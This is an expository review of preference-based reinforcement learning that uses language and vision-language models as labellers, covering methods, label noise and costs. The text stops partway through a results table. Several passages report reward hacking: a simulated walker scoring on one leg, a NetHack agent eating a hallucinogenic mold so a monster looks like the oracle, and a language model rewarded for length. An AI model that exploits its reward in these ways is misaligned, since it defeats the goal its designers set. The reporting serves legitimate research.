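# Preference labels from language and vision-language models: their cost, their dependence on proprietary models, and the effect of their errors on reinforcement learning

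## What is a preference teacher, and why use a model as one?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. At each step it receives a description of its situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, such as one game or one attempt at opening a drawer. Many papers discount later rewards slightly in this total. Training changes the policy to increase the return.

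Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and most tasks people want robots to do have no obvious one. Preference-based reinforcement learning learns one from comparisons. A preference teacher looks at two stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns a reward from hundreds or thousands of these choices, and the policy trains on that reward. The teacher can be a person or, in experiments, a short program. Since 2022 it has increasingly been a large language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text.

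### Why rewards are hard to write

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function of camera pixels and joint angles is high for a clean table and low for a dirty one.

If the only reward is one point for completing the task, an agent that starts by moving at random may never earn it, and then it has nothing to learn from. Rewards for partial progress often need extra equipment. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) cites other groups that installed accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal cameras to follow pouring, and motion capture to track objects.

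A reward can look right and still lead to the wrong behavior. The same paper describes training an agent to control Walker, a simulated two-legged figure from a standard set of test tasks, using the walking reward that comes with it. The agent reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the agent exploits bugs or gaps in the environment. Walker is an example of the first kind, which a better reward can fix.

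A reward learned from comparisons can also have loopholes, some of which may come from the teacher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as an everyday practical problem and gives the example of a language model that produces long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called it a tie, or said the two could not be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. On simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the clips' true scores,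 probably because those scores vary so much in scale. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

To turn answers into a reward, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. The reward model assigns a number to every step of a clip. Write R(A) for the sum of those numbers over clip A, and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

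$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If the sums are 3 and 1, then e³ is about 20.1, e¹ is about 2.7, and the probability is 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the sums, so 103 and 101 would give the same answer. Chess similarly uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model then learns by reducing a cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the teacher's labels:

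$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

Here y is 1 if the teacher preferred A, 0 if it preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a label in favour of A gives a loss of −log 0.88, about 0.13. Training then raises R(A) and lowers R(B), but only slightly, because the prediction was already right. If the gap grew from 2 to 3, the loss would fall to about 0.05. A label in favour of B gives a loss of about 2.13, and training does the reverse. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is P(A ≻ B) − y, so the push on the gap has size 0.12 when the label agrees with the model's prediction and 0.88 when it contradicts it. A tie label moves the two sums closer together.

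With this formula, training moves the reward model towards the teacher's answer whether or not it is correct, and the change is largest when the model had given that answer a low probability. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for wrong answers by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten, even when the choice is obvious. This would lower the 0.88 in the example to about 0.84.

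A label also reflects only the total reward over a clip, not which moment made the clip better, so the reward model has to learn that from many pairs. Even so, with 700 labels the 2017 method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. It also trained Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, to do backflips, a skill that had no existing reward function, using 900 labels given in under an hour.

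### The training loop

PEBBLE, the 2021 method from Lee, Smith and Abbeel, is the base on which much later work builds. It runs as follows.

1. The agent acts without any task. For the first 10,000 steps it earns reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied movement and the teacher has something to judge.
2. The algorithm samples pairs of clips from the agent's stored experience. It can draw them at random, or keep those on which the reward model is least certain, meaning a predicted probability close to one half.
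3. The teacher labels each pair.
4. The algorithm refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far, using the loss above.
5. It relabels the stored experience. Every past step sits in memory with a reward attached, and those rewards came from an older version of the reward model, so the algorithm computes them all again.
6. The policy improves. The agent goes on acting, adds new steps to the store, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards a higher predicted return. After a set number of rounds the loop goes back to step 2.

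Relabelling is the step that saves the most data. Old experience carried outdated rewards, so earlier methods learned only from fresh experience and needed much more of it. With relabelling and 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained directly on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. With 200 comparisons from human teachers, who were the researchers themselves, it also corrected Walker's gait so that it walked naturally on both legs.

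The teacher has to keep providing labels for as long as the policy is changing, which makes the choice of teacher important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the policy exploited what it missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

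### People, scripts and models

People are the natural choice, and for a single training run they are not very expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take roughly five hours of work, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Similarly, in the human test of *LEMUR* (2026), a method for combining conflicting preferences, each teacher gave 200 labels in under 30 minutes. Those teachers were the method's own authors and knew what to look for. But research on learning algorithms requires running many variants several times each, and labeling a hundred runs at five hours each would take one person about three months of full-time work.

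Experimenters therefore use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the environment's true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. It answers instantly, and because the true reward is known, the experimenter can measure exactly how good the resulting policy is. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the script more realistic in *B-Pref*, a set of test tasks for preference-based methods. Their simulated teachers can flip 10% of answers at random, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything useful, call near-equal clips a tie, or give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. The two learning algorithms they tested handled skips and ties well but often did badly with wrong answers.

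For much of training, a perfect script is a fair substitute for a person. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people label each pair on three Walker tasks, took the majority answer, and compared the resulting policies with ones taught by a script. People were the better teachers after the first round of labels, when the agent was still unskilled, but the results stayed close until the last round, when the script did better. On a scale where 1.0 means as good as training on the true reward, the later policies averaged 0.61 with people and 0.96 with the script for standing, 0.80 and 0.91 for walking, and 0.53 and 0.60 for running. They attribute this gap to the agent's attempts looking too alike, once it has nearly mastered a task, for people to tell which is better.

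Other work finds a smaller gap. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels over seven datasets. Two walking datasets account for most of the difference. These comparisons also somewhat favor scripted labels, because the scores are based on the same reward that the script uses to choose its labels. Labels from a person who marked down one-legged walking, for example, would lead to a lower score under that reward.

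But a scripted teacher is useful only in experiments, because it needs the true reward in order to answer, and anyone who has the true reward can train on it directly. The backflip had no reward for a script to add up. The same is true of the egg and the table, so the teacher there has to be a person or a model.

To label a preference, a model needs a written description of the goal and a pair of texts, images or clips to compare. It does not need the true reward, and no person has to judge the pairs. If the goal changes, the developer can rewrite the description and have the model relabel the pairs overnight. However, each label requires computing time or a fee, and nobody knows in advance which labels will be wrong.

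### How models became teachers

The practice began with chatbots. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an assistant at the AI company Anthropic less harmful without collecting human labels for harm. They had the assistant write two replies to a provocative request, then asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which reply was better according to a given principle. They used only about ten principles, written in ordinary English. The model's answers were used to train the reward model for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. They called this "RL from AI Feedback". Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful, at a similar level of helpfulness, than versions trained on human labels.

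Using a model as the teacher was appealing partly because it saved human effort and made it faster to change the objective, which no longer required a new round of data collection. Bai and colleagues also expected models to become competent enough to supervise work that people cannot easily check. But they noted that automating the judgement can make it harder to see how decisions are made.

Researchers then applied the idea to agents that act. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 a description or a few examples of the behaviour a user wanted and had it assign the reward directly, without comparisons. Later that year, *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) went back to comparisons and had the language model Llama 2 choose between two on-screen messages from the dungeon game NetHack. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used images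 instead of text, with a vision-language model as the teacher of simulated robots and PEBBLE as the underlying algorithm.

By October 2026, researchers had used the method on physical robots. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms, on three manipulation tasks entirely on real hardware. Even so, they say such teachers were impractical before their own method, because every query is costly and the models often abstain (decline to choose) when a pair is visually difficult.

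### The two complaints of January 2026

Reviewing earlier work in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) make two complaints about model teachers. They write that "LLM/VLM preferences rely on strong models like GPT" and that "its noise's influence on policy learning within PbRL has not been explored". PbRL is preference-based reinforcement learning, and noise here means labels that contradict the true reward.

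GPT's strength and its proprietary status are separate issues in the complaint about it. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service and on its owner's terms. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, might also be strong. Llama 2 was open-weight, so the complaint already didn't apply to every system in 2023. It may still hold for systems that judge images, which is a harder task. It remains to be settled whether good labels have to come from a proprietary model, and how much they cost from either source.

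Part of the complaint about noise is a claim about the literature and can be checked with a search, but the effect of a real model's mistakes can't be determined that way. B-Pref had already shown that random mistakes can hurt. A real model's mistakes need not be random, however. They may be concentrated on pairs that look nearly the same, where a wrong label perhaps does little damage, or on pairs where the model misses something important, where it could do a lot. So besides counting the wrong labels, one has to know which pairs they fall on, how they affect the reward model, and whether the policy ends up worse than it would with the same number of random errors.

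## How do the main systems turn a model's judgements into a trained policy?

Motif, RL-VLM-F and RL-SaLLM-F, three systems from 2023 and 2024, all get their preference labels from a model and differ mainly in what that model compares. The model compares messages from NetHack in Motif, pictures in RL-VLM-F, and trajectories (the sequences of states an agent passes through) written as text in RL-SaLLM-F. Their labelling models are now several generations old, and later systems have extended all three approaches.

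### Comparing messages from a game

NetHack shows a line of text on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." Motif treats these lines as captions for what has just happened. Unlike PEBBLE, it finishes all the labelling before the policy starts to train.

1. A baseline agent plays for a billion steps while learning to maximise the game score. Klissarov and colleagues save games from different stages of its training, which gives about ten million observations, and draw 500,000 pairs from them.
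2. The chat version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, reads the two messages in each pair. The prompt asks it to describe what it knows about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then answer 1, 2 or None. It also contains a hint to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.
3. A reward model learns from the answers with the cross-entropy loss, treating None as a tie.
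4. The program sets every reward below the median to zero, because the labels behind small differences are unreliable. It divides the rest by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, so a message is worth an eighth as much the second time.
5. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy on this reward, either alone or added to the game's own.

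This kind of reward is called intrinsic because the training program generates it, rather than the environment. The division in step 4 was essential, because without it the agent went after armour and weapons in endless loops. Picking them up is sensible play and Llama 2 rates it highly, but the agent had no action for using them in this version of the game.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The score-trained agent rushed downstairs, because new levels bring points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. In tasks that reward only reaching the third or fourth level, agents trained on the game's reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with RND, a common bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.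 Motif's agents made significant progress on both tasks. RND did better than Motif only on the easiest task, reaching the second level.

The labels also introduced preferences that the score does not reflect. The player in NetHack starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for Motif's agent, although that rate varied widely between training runs.

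Individual judgements could still be poor. Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages. In one published example, it preferred "There is a staircase up here" to a message about solid stone because it wrongly reasoned that the staircase, which leads up, offered a way deeper into the dungeon. The label may well be right anyway, since stairs are more useful than a wall.

### An exploit that depended on the wording

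The hardest test was the oracle task, which gives a reward only when the agent finds a particular character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Agents trained on Motif's reward combined with the game's reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

When Klissarov and colleagues watched the games, they found that the agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. Hallucinating makes monsters look like other characters to the agent. The agent then stood near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the environment marked the task as complete.

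This is reward hacking through a gap in the environment. The agent trained on the game's reward alone never found the trick, probably because it requires surviving for thousands of turns, which the agent trained on both rewards had learned to do from Motif's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce an exploit when combined. When they changed the task so that a hallucinated oracle no longer counted, the agent trained on both rewards still succeeded, but less often.

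They also reworded the prompt, keeping its meaning almost the same. With the new wording, the agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the score task, where many kinds of play earn points. One rewording in one game can't show how common such effects are. But it does suggest that two equally accurate sets of labels could lead to very different policies, an important difference that counting wrong labels can miss.

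Deliberate changes to the prompt also affected the agent's behaviour. Asking for gold more than doubled the gold the agent collected, compared with a prompt that gave no hints, and asking for combat raised kills by 150%. Asking for descents down the stairs increased them by only 17%. The combat prompt also had the unintended effect of making attacks on the pet more rewarding.

Agents reached the third level more often as the Llama 2 model supplying the labels grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Agents trained on the largest model's labels also found the oracle much more consistently, but that result is harder to interpret because, with the default prompt, "finding the oracle" included the hallucination trick.

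### Comparing pictures

Few environments provide captions, and some situations are hard to describe in words, such as the shape of a half-folded cloth, which depends on the positions of many points. RL-VLM-F therefore gives a vision-language model images of the scene.

1. The agent acts in a simulator, and the program stores an image of every step.
2. At regular intervals the program draws random pairs of images from the store.
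3. The model describes each image and any difference between them in terms of the goal. A second prompt gives it back its own description and asks for 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if the text is unsure or there is no difference.
4. The program drops every pair that received −1. Motif, by contrast, keeps such pairs as ties.
5. The reward model, a network that gives a single image a number, trains on the remaining labels. As in PEBBLE, the program then recomputes the reward of all stored experience, and SAC, another standard algorithm, improves the policy.

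The prompts use the same wording for every task except for a short description of the goal, such as "to straighten the blue rope". The policy receives exact positions from the simulator instead of images, so only the reward depends on images.

Wang and colleagues tested seven tasks. One was CartPole, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Three came from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, and sweeping a cube into a hole (Sweep Into). The other three involved soft materials or liquid: folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Google's Gemini-Pro labelled every task except cloth folding, where it did badly, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead.

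RL-VLM-F beat every other method that used only images and a text goal. Two of those methods took their reward from CLIP or BLIP-2, models that measure how well an image matches a caption, and solved only CartPole. A third, RoboCLIP, matches video to text and did poorly on the three Meta-World tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

In the more demanding comparison, with a scripted teacher, RL-VLM-F matched or beat the teacher on six of the seven tasks and lost on cloth folding. GPT-4V's usage limits capped cloth folding at 500 queries, compared with at least 10,000 on the other tasks, so a shortage of labels may partly explain the loss.

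On Sweep Into, the vision-language model was a better teacher than the scripted one. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was the true reward's bonus for grasping the cube, which the arm can push into the hole without grasping. The model's instructions mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole. Wang and colleagues measured success at the task rather than the true reward collected, so the scripted teacher had no built-in advantage. If they are right, some labels counted as errors because they contradict the true reward were better guides to the task than those counted as correct.

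The two-stage prompt also seems to help. When Wang and colleagues combined the questions and the request for a label in one prompt, success fell on three of the four tasks tested.

They also made the tasks easier. They hid the robot in the Meta-World images so that the model would focus on the object, moved the cameras to put the object near the centre of the picture, and started the gripper close to it. In the cloth and rope tasks the robot already held the material at the start, and the glass of water could move only along a line. A simulator can easily hide a robot, but software would have to remove a real one from every picture. The results therefore show that the labels were good enough for simple scenes with a clear view. Even in these scenes, the learned reward was noisy. It rose and fell many times during a recording of an expert completing the task, although on the drawer and ball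 tasks it was still highest when the task was closest to complete.

### Why comparisons and not scores?

Wang and colleagues tested a method that looks simpler, in which the reward model learns to predict a score directly. They used the same labelling models and the same number of queries as RL-VLM-F, but asked for a score between 0 and 1 for a single image, where 1 meant that the goal was achieved. The resulting policies were worse than RL-VLM-F's on all seven tasks.

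On the drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues think that most of the scores were 0, so the reward model could keep its error low by predicting 0 for everything. Comparisons avoid this problem because the vision-language model can still pick which of two nearly shut drawers is slightly further open. However, the scoring prompt described only the top of the scale and gave no guidance on partial progress, so a different prompt might have produced more useful ratings.

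Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared four ways of getting a reward from a model in a broader study later in 2024, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. The model could compare pairs, give scores directly, or write the reward as a computer program, or the reward could be based on the similarity between the model's internal representations of the situation and of the goal. They tested these methods with open-weight models on web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World, and the agents never received the environment's own reward.

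Comparisons were the only source that worked in all four settings, and similarity did worst. Direct scores did almost as well as comparisons on the web tasks, where episodes are short and similar to each other, but fell much further behind in NetHack. Rewards written as code required facts about the scene, such as object positions, in a form a program could read.

Part of the advantage may come from which moments the model compares. Klissarov and colleagues drew observations from throughout an episode instead of only from the end. In a small grid world where the agent must take a key and open a door to reach a goal, the learned reward rose when the agent took the key and again when it opened the door. The agent learned in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

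They also let GPT-4o choose the agent's actions, with no reinforcement learning. This matched the comparison method only on the web tasks. In a separate test, models were relatively poor at predicting the result of an action or identifying which action had led to a situation. A model can apparently recognise progress without being able to choose the actions that produce it, which is a good reason to use its judgements to train a policy instead of having it act directly.

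But comparisons can still produce a poor reward. On Sweep Into, labels from PaliGemma, a small open-weight vision-language model, led to a success rate of only 15%. RL-VLM-F had done well on the same task with Gemini-Pro and images in which the robot was invisible. The model and the images may therefore matter as much as the form of the question.

### Comparing trajectories written as text

A single image doesn't show how the agent reached its current state or how fast it is moving. RL-SaLLM-F, which first appeared in December 2024, gives the language model a whole trajectory as text. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small proprietary model, and addressed what they call query ambiguity. Early in training the agent moves almost at random, so both trajectories in a pair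 are usually poor and differ little in quality.

1. The program writes out two trajectories and asks the model which one better achieves the goal.
2. It asks again with the order reversed, and keeps the label only if the model picks the same trajectory both times.
3. The model takes the better trajectory and writes an improved version that comes closer to the goal.
4. The invented trajectory joins the training data, labelled as better than the one it was based on.
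5. The reward model trains on both kinds of pair, and the rest of the loop follows PEBBLE.

The invented trajectories give the reward model examples of success before the agent has succeeded. The robot never carries them out, and they do not have to be physically possible, so the reward model could learn to give high rewards to movements that the arm cannot make.

The double check in step 2 catches order bias, because a model that always picks the first trajectory will contradict itself when the order changes. The check discarded about 34% to 38% of pairs. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times. If each answer were independently right 75% of the time, the two answers would contradict each other on 37.5% of pairs, both be right on 56.3% and both be wrong on 6.3%, so the surviving labels would be 90% accurate.

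The actual figures were much lower. Label accuracy, measured against the true reward, rose from 58.2% to 64.8% and then to 72.3% as Tu and colleagues built up the method. So the mistakes were not independent. Either the model often repeated the same mistake in both orders, or it was guessing on many pairs and its two guesses happened to agree. The double check helps, but getting the same answer twice is only weak evidence that the label is correct.

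On eight Meta-World tasks, Tu and colleagues compared RL-SaLLM-F with PEBBLE trained on a scripted teacher's labels, and concluded that the language model's feedback can effectively replace the scripted teacher's. This is surprising because more than a quarter of the language model's labels were wrong, while the scripted teacher made no errors. The result suggests that a policy can tolerate many wrong labels, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those errors, because the invented trajectories gave the reward model information that the scripted teacher never supplied.

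Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, applied written trajectories to four-legged robots and robotic hands, which are harder to control and have up to 52 numbers to set at each step. GPT-4o reads records of the robot's speed, height, tilt and foot contacts, five pairs at a time. The researchers used numbers instead of video because they found vision-language models too slow, too expensive and not precise enough at judging movement in video.

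LAPP also lets the standard of judgement change during training by prompting GPT-4o to decide what matters at the current stage. At first, standing up counts as better than lying down, and later the comparison can depend on the robot's gait. RL-VLM-F uses the same goal description throughout training.

The two systems also handle doubtful pairs differently. Where RL-VLM-F drops them, LAPP's prompt discourages "equal" and "incomparable" answers, and the loss assumes that 15% of labels are random, much as Christiano and colleagues did for one human answer in ten. If P is the reward model's predicted probability, the loss uses

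$$P' = 0.85\,P + 0.075$$

P′ never goes below 0.075, so one label that contradicts a confident prediction can add at most −log 0.075, about 2.6, to the loss. The ordinary formula has no such limit. The 15% is an assumption, however, and it treats errors as equally likely on every pair.

A simulated four-legged robot trained with these labels learned to do a backflip, which Jian and colleagues say it could not learn from rewards written by people or by language models. But LAPP adds its learned reward to a hand-written one, so people still have to write a reward. For the backflip, the learned reward had 50 times its usual weight because some of the hand-written terms were very large.

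### Rewards that depend on what came before

RL-VLM-F's reward model gives each image a fixed value, whatever happened earlier. Some tasks cannot be described that way. Suppose an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring, through positions 1 to n and back to 1. If each position is to be worth more than the one before it, the rewards must satisfy

$$r(1) < r(2) < \dots < r(n) < r(1)$$

and this is impossible. However good the labels are, no reward of this form can express the task.

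Motif has a similar limitation. A message such as "The door opens" may signal progress the first time, but a fixed reward would keep rewarding the agent for opening the same door. Motif compensates by dividing the reward by message counts, but counting is difficult in environments where no two observations are exactly alike. In their 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues replaced counting by having the model compare short sequences and telling it to avoid repetition. This worked about as well as counting in NetHack, but only if the reward could depend on earlier observations and the labelling continued while the policy trained. Performance collapsed when all the labels were collected beforehand, as in the original Motif. LAPP addresses the problem with a transformer, a network suited to sequences, which takes the robot's recent history as input when assigning a reward.

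*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), the latest extension of RL-VLM-F, rewards progress directly. It uses the same preference labels to train two reward models. One rates the current image, as before. The other compares that image with the one from 16 steps earlier and gives 1 for progress, −1 for a setback, or 0 if the change is unclear. The policy trains on the average of the two rewards. In the ring task, the rating alone failed but the comparison succeeded.

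Chen and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash for the labels. On six control tasks that RL-VLM-F had also used, both systems succeeded every time, as did an agent rewarded only for completing the task. These tasks therefore no longer distinguish the methods, at least when each run is scored only by its best checkpoint. The methods do differ on four tasks in Minecraft, an open-world video game. The table gives the success rates.

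| Minecraft task | VLM-AR3L | RL-VLM-F | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Spider | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Milk Cow | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Shear Sheep | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Hunt Cow | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Each figure comes from three training runs with five test episodes each. RL-VLM-F's standard errors on these tasks range from 0.22 to 0.38, so the gaps on Shear Sheep and Hunt Cow could easily be due to chance. But VLM-AR3L did better on all four tasks, and its results varied much less from run to run.

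Chen and colleagues also tried asking the vision-language model about progress at every step instead of using the second reward model, but this cost more and worked less well. They think a network trained on many answers averages out some of the noise in individual judgements. The network still needs a check similar to the one in RL-SaLLM-F, so it compares each pair of images in both orders and gives no reward unless the two results agree. Removing that check led to clearly worse policies.

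## What do the labels cost, and must they come from proprietary models?

Wang and colleagues let RL-VLM-F request labels for up to 20,000 pairs on each of its three Meta-World tasks, 12,000 each on the rope and water-glass tasks, and 10,000 on CartPole. GPT-4V's quota limited cloth folding to 500 pairs. Each pair took two model calls, so querying all 20,000 pairs for one Meta-World task took 40,000 calls. Only the first call for each pair included images.

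These budgets are much larger than the 1,400 labels PEBBLE used for locomotion or the 900 used to train Hopper to do backflips. RL-VLM-F probably needs more partly because a single image contains less information than a clip and some of its labels are wrong. It also picks pairs at random, so it uses some labels on comparisons its reward model could already predict.

The budgets are upper limits. On the Meta-World tasks, the program labels 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, so it would use its full budget only after 500 rounds, or two million steps.

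Fewer labels per round may also be enough. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels per round on four Meta-World tasks. Five gave the worst results on every task, but 10, 20 and 40 differed little. Their agent also received the environment's reward for completing the task. RL-VLM-F's agent has only the learned reward, so it may need more labels.

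### Time

Wu and colleagues timed labelling by InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model with 78 billion parameters, on their own eight Nvidia A800 data-centre GPUs. Each pair took 29.87 seconds. When they used the model to run RL-VLM-F on a drawer-opening task, reaching a 30% success rate took 1,640 pairs and 13.6 hours. The model abstained on 55.5% of those pairs, leaving 729 usable labels at about 67 seconds each.

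At that speed, labelling 20,000 pairs one after another would take 166 hours, or almost seven days, for a single training run. The 40 pairs in a round don't depend on each other, so a system with enough capacity could avoid much of this wait by labelling them all at once. The rounds must still happen in order, because the policy changes between them. If each round took 30 seconds, 500 rounds would take a little over four hours. A large commercial service could probably label 40 pairs at once if the customer's quota allowed it, but a laboratory with one machine probably could not.

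### Money

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, a small piece of text or image, with a higher price for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. For N pairs, the bill is

$$\text{cost} = N \times \frac{t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where t is the number of tokens per pair and p is the price in dollars per million tokens, for input and output.

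Suppose an image takes 1,000 tokens, the questions take 200 in each call, and the model's description takes 300. The first call then has 2,200 input tokens. The second has 500, because it repeats the questions and includes the description. Each pair therefore takes 2,700 input tokens and about 300 output tokens, so 20,000 pairs take 54 million input tokens and about 6 million output tokens.

The table uses two assumed sets of round-number prices, not taken from any company's price list. The expensive model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the cheap one costs $0.10 and $0.40. The human figure scales up Christiano and colleagues' estimate of five hours and $36 for 5,000 labels.

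| Who labels 20,000 pairs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person at the US minimum wage | About 20 hours | About $144 |
| An expensive model, through a paid service | Depends on the quota | $420 |
| A cheap model, through a paid service | Depends on the quota | $7.80 |
| InternVL3-78B on eight GPUs, one pair at a time | 166 hours | About 1,330 GPU-hours |

If the laboratory rented its GPUs at $1 an hour each, the last row would cost about $1,330, or less if it labelled several pairs at once. The bill for a paid service also depends heavily on how much the model writes. A model that produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would add 40 million output tokens, which would cost $1,000 at the higher price and $16 at the lower one.

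With these assumptions, the expensive model costs almost three times as much as minimum-wage labour, and the cheap one about a twentieth as much. But the figure for human labour leaves out recruiting people, checking their work and keeping them on call. RL-VLM-F's schedule would require someone to label 40 pairs, which takes two or three minutes, and then come back for another 40 after the agent's next 4,000 steps, up to 500 times. Avoiding those interruptions may matter more to a laboratory than the wages.

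The cost of labelling grows quickly when researchers repeat experiments. Wang and colleagues trained five policies on each of seven tasks. If every run had used its full allowance, they would have needed 472,500 labelled pairs. Those labels would cost about $9,900 with the expensive model, $3,400 with people and $184 with the cheap model. InternVL3-78B would take 163 days to label the pairs one at a time at the speed Wu and colleagues measured. Motif avoids most of the repeated labelling because it finishes labelling before training starts, so many policies can share one set of labels.

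Cost also affects which experiments researchers run. To test the parts of their method separately, Wu and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a program that abstained and made mistakes at rates based on those of five open-weight models. This made the tests affordable, but their results depend on how well the program imitates a real model.

On a physical robot, labelling can be a small part of the work. Wu and colleagues used 720 comparisons labelled by a model to teach the Mobile ALOHA to open a drawer, 660 for a window and 500 for pushing a ball. At three to five seconds per answer, a person could have labelled the drawer comparisons in an hour or less. Training on the drawer took 18,200 steps in episodes of 50, or 364 episodes, and a person still had to be there to put the drawer back by hand between episodes.

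### Does a strong labeller have to be proprietary?

Some evidence supports Li and colleagues' complaint that these methods rely on "strong models like GPT". On cloth folding, policies trained with GPT-4V's labels did much better than those trained with Gemini-Pro's, which is a good reason to think that the choice of model matters. Wang and colleagues suggest that a crumpled cloth requires more complex visual reasoning than a drawer or a ball. But GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro are both proprietary, so the result doesn't show that an open-weight model would have failed.

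In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), Dong, He and colleagues asked language models to compare trajectories in Darkroom, a simple game where an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid and earns one point for every step it spends on a goal square. The models received the goal and the list of squares visited. If both trajectories reached the goal, the models had to choose the one with more points.

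Four open-weight Qwen2.5 models did poorly. Three were general-purpose models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the fourth was a 7-billion-parameter version trained for mathematics. Dong and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them but say the main problem was counting how often the goal appeared in the list. GPT-4.1, given the same prompt, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly.

The proprietary model's win is hard to interpret because the test mixes the effect of the model with the effect of running code. A published sample reply from that model includes a short Python program that counts the steps each trajectory spent on the goal. In that example, one trajectory spent 68 of its 100 steps there and the other 71, a difference that is easy to miss when reading a list but trivial for a program to find. Dong and colleagues describe the solution as a model with access to tools, but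 they did not give the Qwen models the same tool. Darkroom is also an unusual case for a preference teacher, since anyone who knows the goal square can write a program that labels every pair perfectly.

### Systems that use open-weight models

Motif's use of Llama 2 showed that an open-weight model can label text. It is less clear whether open-weight models can judge images of robots well enough, since the small model PaliGemma did badly on the Sweep Into task.

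Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that preference labels can come from open models. They ran RL-VLM-F with InternVL3-78B on six Meta-World tasks and compared it with PEBBLE, which got its labels from a scripted teacher that never made a mistake. The table shows average success rates over the last tenth of training.

| Task | RL-VLM-F with InternVL3-78B | PEBBLE with a scripted teacher |
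|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 33.9% | 10.0% |
| Close drawer | 98.8% | 88.1% |
| Press button from above | 17.9% | 41.2% |
| Push ball into goal | 75.4% | 91.0% |
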